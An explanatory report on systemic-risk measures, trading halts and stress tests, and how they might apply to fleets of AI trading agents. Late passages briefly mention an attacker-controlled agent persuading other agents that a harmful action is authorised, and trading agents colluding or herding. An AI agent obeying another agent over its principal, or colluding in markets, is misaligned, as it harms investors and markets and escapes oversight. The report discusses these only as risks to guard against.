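ΔCoVaRᵢ = (system's VaR when firm i's loss equals its own VaR) − (system's VaR when firm i's loss is at its median)

They estimate ΔCoVaR with a quantile regression, which relates a firm's losses to the system's bad outcomes rather than its average ones. For example, suppose the system's VaR rises by 0.4 percentage points for every extra percentage point a firm loses. If the firm's VaR is 12 points above its median loss, its ΔCoVaR is 4.8 points.

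Adrian and Brunnermeier used weekly share prices for 1,823 US financial firms from 1971 to 2013. They found that a firm's VaR was a poor guide to its ΔCoVaR. Using data up to the end of 2006, they predicted over a third of the differences between firms' ΔCoVaR during the 2007–2009 crisis, while a similar forecast based on VaR predicted none. However, they were predicting their own measure, not which firms would fail or how much harm they would do.

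The measure can also understate the danger, because it considers a loss exactly equal to the firm's VaR and ignores larger ones. *On dependence consistency of CoVaR and some other systemic risk measures* (2012) tested this with simulated losses. When a firm was in distress, the system's losses should have exceeded CoVaR 5% of the time, but they did so about 25% of the time in the case where the firm's losses and the system's were most closely linked.

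#### Marginal and systemic expected shortfall

Acharya and colleagues reverse the order and look at how a firm does when the system is in trouble. Marginal expected shortfall (MES) is the firm's average loss on the worst 5% of days for the market, so a year of daily share prices is enough to estimate it. Systemic expected shortfall (SES) is the amount of capital the firm is likely to lack in a crisis:

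SESᵢ = E[z·aᵢ − wᵢ | W < z·A]

Here aᵢ is the firm's assets, wᵢ is the capital it has left, A and W are the totals for all firms, and z is the fraction of assets that firms need as capital. If z is 8%, a bank with $100 billion of assets needs $8 billion. If it would have $3 billion left in a crisis, its SES is $5 billion.

The two approaches can rank firms differently. Adrian and Brunnermeier give the example of a venture capital firm that would suffer in any crisis but whose own distress would be little evidence of a wider one. A regulator who measured only the firm's losses in a crisis would judge it dangerous. Acharya and colleagues reply that, under some assumptions, CoVaR rates two firms as equally risky if they are equally correlated with the market, even if one's share price is far more volatile.

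Acharya and colleagues tested MES on 102 large US financial firms. MES from the year to June 2007 and leverage together helped explain which firms' shares fell most between July 2007 and December 2008, though leverage explained about four times as much as MES. The firms' own volatility and expected shortfall explained almost nothing. Freddie Mac, a mortgage company that the government later took over, ranked only 61st by MES but second once the researchers included leverage. MES also became less useful when they calculated it from data only a few months older.

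#### SRISK

Brownlees and Engle object that estimating SES in this way requires data from a crisis that has already happened. Their alternative, SRISK, combines a firm's balance sheet with a simulation of its share price:

SRISKᵢ = k·Dᵢ − (1 − k)·Wᵢ·(1 − LRMESᵢ)

D is the firm's debt, W is now the market value of its own shares, and k, set at 8%, is the capital it needs as a fraction of its assets. LRMES is the fraction of their value the shares would be expected to lose if the market fell by more than 10% in a month. Suppose a bank has $90 billion of debt and shares worth $10 billion, which would lose 40% in such a fall. Its equity would fall to $6 billion and its assets to $96 billion, so it would need about $7.7 billion of capital and be $1.7 billion short.

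As early as the first quarter of 2005, SRISK ranked Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers among the most dangerous US firms, and all five were later central to the crisis. But by the same measure, Citigroup and the insurer AIG appeared to have enough capital until July 2007, and both later needed government support.

Brownlees and Engle also tested whether SRISK in March 2008 predicted how much support each of 95 firms would later receive from the Federal Reserve. Simpler measures, such as size and volatility, explained 18.2% of the variation in support. Adding SRISK raised this to 21.5%, a useful but small improvement.

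SRISK can also be too low because it lets possible surpluses cancel possible shortfalls. A firm equally likely to be $5 billion short or have a $5 billion surplus would have an SRISK of zero, although it has a 50% chance of needing help. A research note from the Federal Reserve (2020) finds that SRISK is generally biased downward and proposes a corrected version.

### From a share to a tax

Acharya and colleagues derive the tax that would make banks take account of the harm they do to others. It has two main parts. The first covers the expected cost to the government of guaranteeing the bank's debts, and depends only on the bank's own risk. The second covers the harm from a systemic crisis:

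(e/c) × (probability of a crisis) × SESᵢ

Here e is the harm to the economy for each dollar of capital the banks together lack, and c is the banks' cost of raising capital. If e is 2, c is 1 and the chance of a crisis is 2%, the bank with an SES of $5 billion would pay $200 million.

The failures of Barings in 1995 and Lehman Brothers in 2008 show why the two parts are separate. The rest of the system was healthy when Barings, a British bank, failed, and the Dutch bank ING took it over with little disruption. When Lehman failed, many other firms were also short of capital. A bank whose losses would come while the rest of the system is healthy, as those of Barings did, should pay little of the second part, however risky it is. In a set of slides, Pedersen (2018) lists two alternatives that could have a similar effect to a tax: higher capital requirements for banks with a high SES, and compulsory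 insurance against systemic losses.

Unlike a tighter limit for everyone, such a tax would fall almost entirely on the agents that add most to the system's risk. Halving all 100 agents' positions would cut the system's expected shortfall in the worst 1% of outcomes from 5,050 to 2,525, while halving only the fifty exposed agents' positions would cut it to 2,550. Under the limit for everyone, the independent agents would therefore give up half their profits to reduce the shortfall by another 25. If each unit of loss in those outcomes did 2 units of harm to outsiders, a tax would charge each exposed agent 2 a year and each independent agent 0.02. An exposed agent could avoid nearly all of the tax by exchanging the shared risk for an independent one of the same size, which a limit on its own losses would give it no reason to do.

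Limits on individual risk can still help the system. *Systemic risk and individual risk* (Yongoua Tchikanda, 2017) studied 83 banks in 17 EU countries from 1999 to 2013 and found that individually riskier banks also had higher SRISK. The paper is a preliminary draft, and part of the link is probably built into the measures, because a bank with little capital tends to do badly on both.

The tax formula also assumes that harm rises in proportion to the missing capital. If harm instead jumps at a threshold, as in the earlier example of a market that collapses once 500 agents sell, SES would be a poor basis for the charge.

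### Can a regulator measure the shares well enough?

Danielsson, James and colleagues (2015), in *Can We Prove a Bank Guilty of Creating Systemic Risk?*, compare two policies. A regulator can require every bank to hold enough capital to prevent a crisis, or require this only of banks that a measure identifies as dangerous beyond a reasonable doubt. Using estimates from the Basel Committee, they assume that the first policy costs 0.72% of national output a year, and that doing nothing costs an average of 2.64% a year in crises. If one bank in ten is dangerous and the measure catches a fraction φ of those, the second policy costs:

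(1 − φ) × 2.64% + φ × 0.1 × 0.72%

Targeting is cheaper than treating every bank as dangerous only if φ, the share of dangerous banks caught, is at least 75%. In tests on the 200 largest US financial firms, using daily data from 1974 to 2012, MES caught an average of 39% of the dangerous banks and CoVaR caught 6%. At 39%, targeting would cost about 1.6% of output a year, more than twice as much as treating every bank as dangerous. An earlier version of the paper, *Dealing with systematic risk when we measure it badly* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2012), concludes that a regulator with such poor measurements should use a simple leverage ratio instead.

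This is strong evidence against imposing tough rules on only a few banks, but weaker evidence against a graded tax, which doesn't require proof that a particular bank is dangerous. If the errors roughly cancel out over the years, a bank that takes more shared risk can still expect to pay more. The regulator could also set a higher minimum for every bank and add a tax on top. The 75% threshold also depends on how costly crises are. If they did no lasting damage, the average cost of doing nothing would be 0.8% of output, and the same formula would give a threshold of only about 11%. Danielsson and colleagues reasonably think it would be rash to rely on that assumption.

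#### Few crises to learn from

Measurements are poor partly because crises are rare. The worst 1% of weeks in Adrian and Brunnermeier's 42 years of data are only 22 weeks. Acharya and colleagues try to get around this by extrapolating from ordinary bad days. They assume that extreme losses follow a power law and multiply MES by (5%/p)^(1/ζ), where p is the probability of the crisis event and ζ describes how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. For an event that happens on one day in 2,500, the multiplier is 5 if ζ is 3 but about 11 if ζ is 2, so a modest disagreement about ζ can more than double a bank's estimated loss in a crisis.

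#### Calm prices

Like VaR, ΔCoVaR is low when markets are calm, as they were during the credit boom of 2003–2006. A tax based on it would have been low while banks were borrowing heavily and would have risen during the crisis, when they could least afford it. Adrian and Brunnermeier therefore also forecast ΔCoVaR up to two years ahead from features such as a firm's size, leverage and reliance on short-term debt. This forecast was relatively high during the boom, and it depends on facts that supervisors can check more reliably than the size of rare losses.

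#### Agents that respond to the charge

A tax is supposed to change behaviour, but that change can make the measurements used to set the tax obsolete. Suppose the fifty exposed agents avoid the tax by moving their money into another asset. If they all choose the same one, as agents that run on the same model might well do, they will still fail together, even though their shares estimated from past data may now be only about 1 each.

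Adrian and Brunnermeier warn that regulators should not use ΔCoVaR as an explicit target or to set systemic taxes. They also see an advantage in how it changes, because it can give firms a reason to drop a risk that too many others have taken on. That would work only if the regulator updated the charges before the agents crowded together again.

### What a charge on AI agents would require

These measures do not transfer easily to AI agents, because they rely on share prices and an individual agent has none. A regulator could use the results of each agent's account instead, but a model update could make years of results irrelevant at once. As *Backtesting Systemic Risk Forecasts using Multi-Objective Elicitability* (2021) explains, forecasting CoVaR or MES requires a good model of each party's losses and of how those losses depend on one another. Modelling that dependence for AI agents would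 require at least three kinds of information.

| Information | Who can observe it | What that person may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Which model and version each agent uses | The developer, or the company that supplies the agent | What each agent holds, and which other models respond alike |
| What each agent holds and owes | Its principal, broker and lenders | What agents with accounts elsewhere hold |
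| What triggers each agent to buy or sell | Its principal, or whoever set its limits | Other agents' triggers, and how the model will react to unfamiliar events |

Looking at only one feature that agents share, such as their model, could be misleading. Suppose 60 of 100 trading agents use the same model, but 30 of them hold shares and 30 hold government bonds. The other 40 use various models and hold the same shares, with similar loss limits. If share prices fall, the 70 agents that hold shares may all sell. A charge based only on the model would miss 40 of these sellers and penalise the 30 agents that hold bonds and had no reason to sell.

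Only a regulator with the legal power to demand all three kinds of information could combine them, and it would have to keep them secret, because a trader who knew the price at which many agents had to sell could profit by selling just before they did. Collecting the information might take too long if agents changed their holdings every few seconds, so the regulator would probably have to base charges on typical holdings.

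AI agents are easier to test than banks because a developer can run copies of them through thousands of simulated crises. A regulator would not have to wait for a real crisis to see which agents act together. The results would be useful only if the copies had holdings and limits similar to those of the agents in use, which the developer may not know.

Nobody has yet shown that such a charge would work. Nagaraj and Lee call fitting their own model to data from real deployments and markets the central open problem. They recommend limiting dependence on any single foundation model (a general-purpose model on which many agents are built) before problems arise. A simple charge could encourage this by rising with the share of similar accounts that use one model. It would make sense for developers to pay it, since they can see how widely customers use their models. Principals could pay a charge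 based on their holdings and leverage. But if the most popular model was also the most accurate, the charge on model use might push some principals towards less accurate models.

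## What do system-wide safeguards add to limits on each principal?

In November 2010, six months after the flash crash, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. Some brokers had been letting customers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange in the broker's name. The rule requires brokers to run automatic checks before an order reaches the exchange and to block any order that would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. The checks must also block orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is odd or they repeat earlier orders.

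Such checks are meant to prevent losses like those of the trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. Knight had installed new software on only seven of its eight servers, and the eighth began to run old code. While handling 212 customer orders, that server sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, had sold short about $3.2 billion of others, and lost more than $460 million. In 2013, in the first case under the rule, the SEC fined Knight $12 million because the firm's checks did not stop orders when its total positions grew too large.

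Like the order checks in the European regulation, this rule would do little about the 1,000 agents, because their orders are of ordinary size. If a principal has borrowed, selling reduces her debt, so a credit check gives her broker no reason to object. Even if all 1,000 used the same broker, it would compare their orders with what it could afford to lose, not with how much the market could absorb. The rule covers securities but not futures, so it would not have applied to the $4.1 billion E-mini sale.

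### Trading halts

A trading halt stops everyone at once, whatever their own limits allow. The US had market-wide halts before the flash crash, but they took effect only if the Dow fell 10%, and a fall of that size did not stop trading after 2:30 p.m. Exchanges began pausing individual shares in June 2010 and introduced the present rules in 2013.

| Safeguard | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, first level | S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous close | 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
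| Market-wide, second level | 13% fall | The same |
| Market-wide, third level | 20% fall | Trading ends for the day |
| Single share | Price reaches the edge of a band around its recent average, usually 5% either side for large companies | No trades outside the band, and a five-minute pause if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds |

The S&P 500 was down more than 8% at its lowest point on 6 May 2010, so today's rules would have halted trading across the whole market. The price bands would also have prevented any share from trading at one cent.

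Trading halts work by giving buyers time to arrive. In the earlier selling-loop example, the price could not settle if it fell by 0.12% each time the agents sold 1% of their holdings. If a halt attracted enough buyers to reduce that fall to 0.05%, a 1% shock would lower the price by only about 1.8% in total. But a halt leaves the agents just as far over their limits, so if no buyers come, the selling resumes when the market reopens.

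The single-share rules worked poorly on 24 August 2015. The S&P 500 fell about 5% soon after opening, too little for a market-wide halt, but exchanges paused individual securities 1,278 times. Most of the 471 securities affected were ETFs and similar products. A market maker values an ETF using the prices of the shares it holds, and protects itself by trading those shares. When some of them were paused or had not yet opened, many market makers stayed away. Some ETFs briefly fell by more than 30%, far more than the shares they held. The pauses limited risk in one security at a time but made others harder to trade, so exchanges later changed how they reopen a security after a pause.

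The market-wide halts did better in March 2020, when the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days (the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th) as the pandemic spread. The index's losses never reached the 13% level, although it closed 12% down on the 16th. A working group of exchanges and other firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended, and the SEC made them permanent in 2022. This is only modest evidence that the halts helped, since nobody knows how prices would have moved without them.

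#### The rush to sell first

Critics worry about a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so make it more likely. Suppose the market is down 6% and an investor must sell today. If the market recovers slightly, she can sell at 5.5% down. If it keeps falling and there are no halts, she can sell at 7.5% down. With a halt at 7%, she may be stuck until the market reopens at 9% down. Without halts, she should sell immediately only if she thinks the chance of a further fall is above 25%. With the halt, that threshold drops to about 14%. Every investor who sells early also makes the halt more likely.

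China's experience in January 2016 fits this argument. Its new rules stopped stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On both 4 and 7 January, the market fell 5%, reopened after the pause, and soon extended its loss to 7%. On the 7th, this took about half an hour. The authorities suspended the rules that evening, after they had been in force for four trading days.

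The US working group found no significant magnet effect in March 2020, but on three of the four days the halt came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush to sell. The wide gap between the first two US thresholds probably helps prevent such a rush, because a trader who fails to sell before the first halt has less reason to fear an immediate second one.

AI agents could make trading halts less useful. A fifteen-minute halt gives people time to find money or check whether the news is true, but agents that use the same model may spend that time reaching the same conclusion. They could then all return with orders to sell.

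### Stress tests of the whole system

An ordinary stress test checks whether each bank has enough capital to withstand a given scenario. In June 2023 the Bank of England began a different exercise, the system-wide exploratory scenario, with about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms. Each firm described how it would respond to a severe ten-day market shock. The Bank combined the answers, worked out how the firms' actions would affect one another, and asked the firms to respond again under the resulting conditions.

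The results, published in November 2024, showed that some funds expected to raise more cash through repo, short-term borrowing against bonds, than some banks planned to lend them. Suppose ten funds each count on borrowing £1 billion from a bank that will lend £4 billion in total. Each fund's plan looks sound on its own, but together the funds are £6 billion short. The exercise also suggested that the sterling corporate bond market could seize up, because firms wanted to sell more than others would buy.

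Such findings can lead to better limits on individual firms. After the 2022 gilt crisis, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which oversees the whole financial system, recommended that LDI funds be able to survive a rise in gilt yields of at least about 2.5 percentage points. A rise from 4% to 6.5% cuts the price of a typical 30-year gilt by about a third. A fund with assets three times its equity would lose nearly all of that equity, so it would have to borrow less to meet the standard. The standard applies to each fund separately, but it is meant to prevent the funds from being forced to sell at the same time again.

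The exercise took 17 months and covered only one scenario, and firms may act differently when their own money is at stake. Software agents can help with some of these problems because researchers can run the same agents through many crises. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, describes experiments with the BIS and Germany's Bundesbank on which features of an agent's design lead to herding. These simulations could also test remedies, such as giving agents goals that include financial stability.

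### Watching for crowded positions and shared models

The collapse of Archegos in March 2021 shows why someone needs to see a client's total exposure across banks. The firm, which managed investor Bill Hwang's fortune, had used several banks to make large bets on the same few shares. Each bank could see its own trades with Archegos but not the others'. When the shares fell, the banks rushed to sell and together lost more than $10 billion. A jury later found that Hwang had committed fraud, so Archegos is not an example of a prudent agent, but banks have the same partial view of an honest client who uses several of them.

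Large US hedge fund managers already report holdings and borrowing confidentially to regulators, but they have up to 60 days after each quarter ends. Since 2023 they have also had to report certain emergencies, such as very large losses, within 72 hours. Neither deadline would help much with agents that build up similar positions within a day.

Nagaraj and Lee suggest a way to check whether supervisors are collecting the right information. A supervisor first estimates the total risk agent by agent, then tries to predict that total from the few things she monitors regularly, such as how many agents use each model. If these explain 70% of the variation, the other 30% comes from something she isn't monitoring. The test does not identify what that is, because agents that share a hidden weakness, pass faults to one another or imitate one another can all produce the same pattern in the total. Distinguishing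 these causes would require varying which agents can communicate and observing what changes.

### Diversity and separation

Rules could also require agents to use different models, or keep groups of agents apart. Nagaraj and Lee show how these measures can contain a fault that spreads through shared tools or accounts. Suppose each agent is connected to four others on average, and a fault has a 50% chance of passing along each connection. An affected agent then infects about two others, and in a very large network an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80% of the agents. If more varied models cut the chance to 20%, the fault would die out after reaching a handful of agents. Splitting the original network into four isolated groups would limit an outbreak to about 20% of all agents if it started in only one group.

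Forced selling can spread without such connections because everyone in a market sees the same price. Separation would help only if the groups also faced different conditions. In the earlier example of agents that defer to one another more under stress, the expected shortfall could not fall below 2.75 units. If the agents formed ten groups whose periods of stress were independent, the figure would drop to about 1.75. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that nobody can divide a market-wide panic this way, and that no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents defer more under stress.

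Separation seems more practical for keeping services running. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of computers worldwide. Breeden asks whether key financial firms should have completely separate back-up systems, and whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions, as under a Ukrainian scheme launched in 2022. A back-up that installed the same update would fail too, so the separation has to extend to suppliers.

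A diversity rule for trading agents would be harder to write. A cap on how many agents may use one company's model would not guarantee that agents make different decisions, because models from different companies share many errors and the agents' holdings and limits may still match.

### When detection comes too late

Halts and monitoring are attempts to catch trouble once it has started. Nagaraj and Lee argue that this cannot reduce irreversible harm. In their model, each agent can take an action that does θ units of harm and cannot be undone. It normally does so with probability φ₀. A common shock, which has probability p, raises this to φ for the fraction g of agents that are exposed to it. Prevention of strength c, between 0 and 1, removes that fraction of the increase. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall of the average harm approaches:

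θφ₀ + θg(φ − φ₀)(1 − c) × p/(1 − τ)

The result holds if p is at most 1 − τ. The proof follows the earlier one for a common shock, but the average harm now converges to θφ₀ without the shock and θφ₀ + θg(φ − φ₀)(1 − c) with it.

Suppose θ = 100, φ₀ = 0.1%, φ = 50%, p = 1%, τ = 0.95 and 60% of the agents are exposed.

| Change | Expected shortfall of the average harm |
|---|---|
| None | 6.1 |
| Add more agents | 6.1 |
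| Halve the share of agents exposed | 3.1 |
| Prevention that removes half of the increase | 3.1 |
| Both of these | 1.6 |
| Detection after the action | 6.1 |
| **Detection that stops half of the actions in time** | 3.0 |

The last row is not part of Nagaraj and Lee's model. They assume that detection works "only after the irreversible action", so it cannot change how often agents take the action. Their conclusion that detection doesn't help follows directly from this assumption. If detection sometimes came early enough to stop the action, it would reduce harm as prevention does. They would probably call such a control prevention, so the theorem is correct, but partly by definition.

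Whether detection comes too late therefore depends on the action. CME's automatic pause in 2010 took effect before further orders could push the price down, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. A company's collapse, or a payment that the recipient has already spent, is harder to reverse. Reed and colleagues argue that supervisors cannot manage an autonomous system's risks effectively if they review its conduct only afterwards.

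Nagaraj and Lee add a third way to reduce the harm when agents can message one another. An agent that an attacker controls could persuade others that a harmful action is authorised. Suppose 10% of agents are exposed at first. If each exposed agent exposes an average of 0.5 others, about 18% end up exposed. If each exposes an average of two others, about 83% do, and the figure would be about 80% even if hardly any were exposed at first. In that case, restricting which agents can contact each other would reduce the harm more than reducing the initial exposure. Agents could also check whether an instruction comes from their principal, and refuse to treat another agent's request as having their principal's authority.

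### Policy on AI agents in late 2026

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to run stress tests specifically for market shocks caused by AI. It also asked the Treasury to designate the main AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would let regulators oversee them directly. The committee accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach.

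FIN's *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026) reports that the Bank, the Treasury and the FCA all rejected that description. In the Bank's April reply, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not promise a separate one for AI-driven market shocks. The Bank would use AI scenarios to inform its wider stress tests, include them in cyber and operational tests, and continue its work on herding. CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* reports that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed the Bank's work but criticised the Treasury's "apparent inertia". The Treasury expected to make its first decisions on critical third parties during 2026.

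The powers over critical third parties are poorly suited to the problem of the 1,000 agents. They are meant to manage the risks from a supplier's service failing or being disrupted, but a model can recommend the same sale to every customer while working perfectly.

In her speech on 30 June, Breeden said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a human could not realistically approve everything they did. She suggested possible circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw this as a potential shift by the Bank, which had insisted for years that its existing frameworks were enough. But Breeden presented these measures as options to explore, and a switch designed for faulty models might not be used when sound models all sold together.

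That autumn, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and make it harder to trade (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). In its November assessment, the committee then considered what might happen if many agents at different institutions responded to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

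Plans for testing have focused on other dangers. In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank of England was still considering an AI exercise while it ran a system-wide test of private markets. In November the Bank confirmed that its 2027 operational resilience test would include advanced AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). But that test covers cyberattacks and disrupted services, so it will not show whether trading agents would all sell at once.

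International work is also at an early stage. On 10 June 2026 the FSB began consulting on sound practices for individual institutions to adopt AI responsibly. These may make each institution safer without addressing what institutions do together. A week later, G7 leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the risks further. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 came closer to a system-wide approach. It recommended that authorities consider new or modified trading halts for AI-driven markets, review margin requirements, and collect more information about AI use by firms other than banks.

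### The case against more rules

One reason to wait is that the danger has not yet arrived. In April the Financial Policy Committee found no evidence that financial firms were using advanced AI in ways that threatened the system, though it warned that this could change quickly. Breeden likewise said in her speech that trading firms use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work, such as research. She also cited estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate it would grow 64-fold in two years, so a detailed rule could be out of date before it took effect. But that speed also makes it risky to wait for a crisis before starting to collect information.

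Rules can also increase concentration. Suppose a rule requires £1 million of testing a year for each trading model. If 100 firms each used their own model, they would spend £100 million a year, but if they could all use one supplier's model, the tests would cost £1 million. A rule meant to make each model safer would then encourage firms to depend on the same one.

Risk may also move to firms that the rules do not cover. In the selling loop with γ = 0.05, cutting every agent's ratio of assets to equity from 10 to 5 reduces the total fall after a 1% shock from 1.8% to 1.25%. But if a regulator capped the ratio at 5 and 40% of the holdings moved to unregulated firms with a ratio of 20, the total fall would be 2%, more than before the cap. In this example, the cap increases the total fall if more than a third of the holdings move. This is a reason to apply rules to activities wherever they take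 place, which is difficult when the firms are in other countries.

Common rules can make agents act alike. Suppose 100 market makers each offer to buy $10 million of shares, and a regulator requires all of them to pause once prices fall 3%. A 3% fall would then remove all $1 billion of buying. If their pause levels were spread evenly between 2% and 7%, $800 million would remain. A regulator could keep this variety by requiring every firm to have a pause rule without fixing the level, or by assigning different levels at random. Firms assigned the highest levels would bear more risk than their rivals and would probably want to be paid for it.
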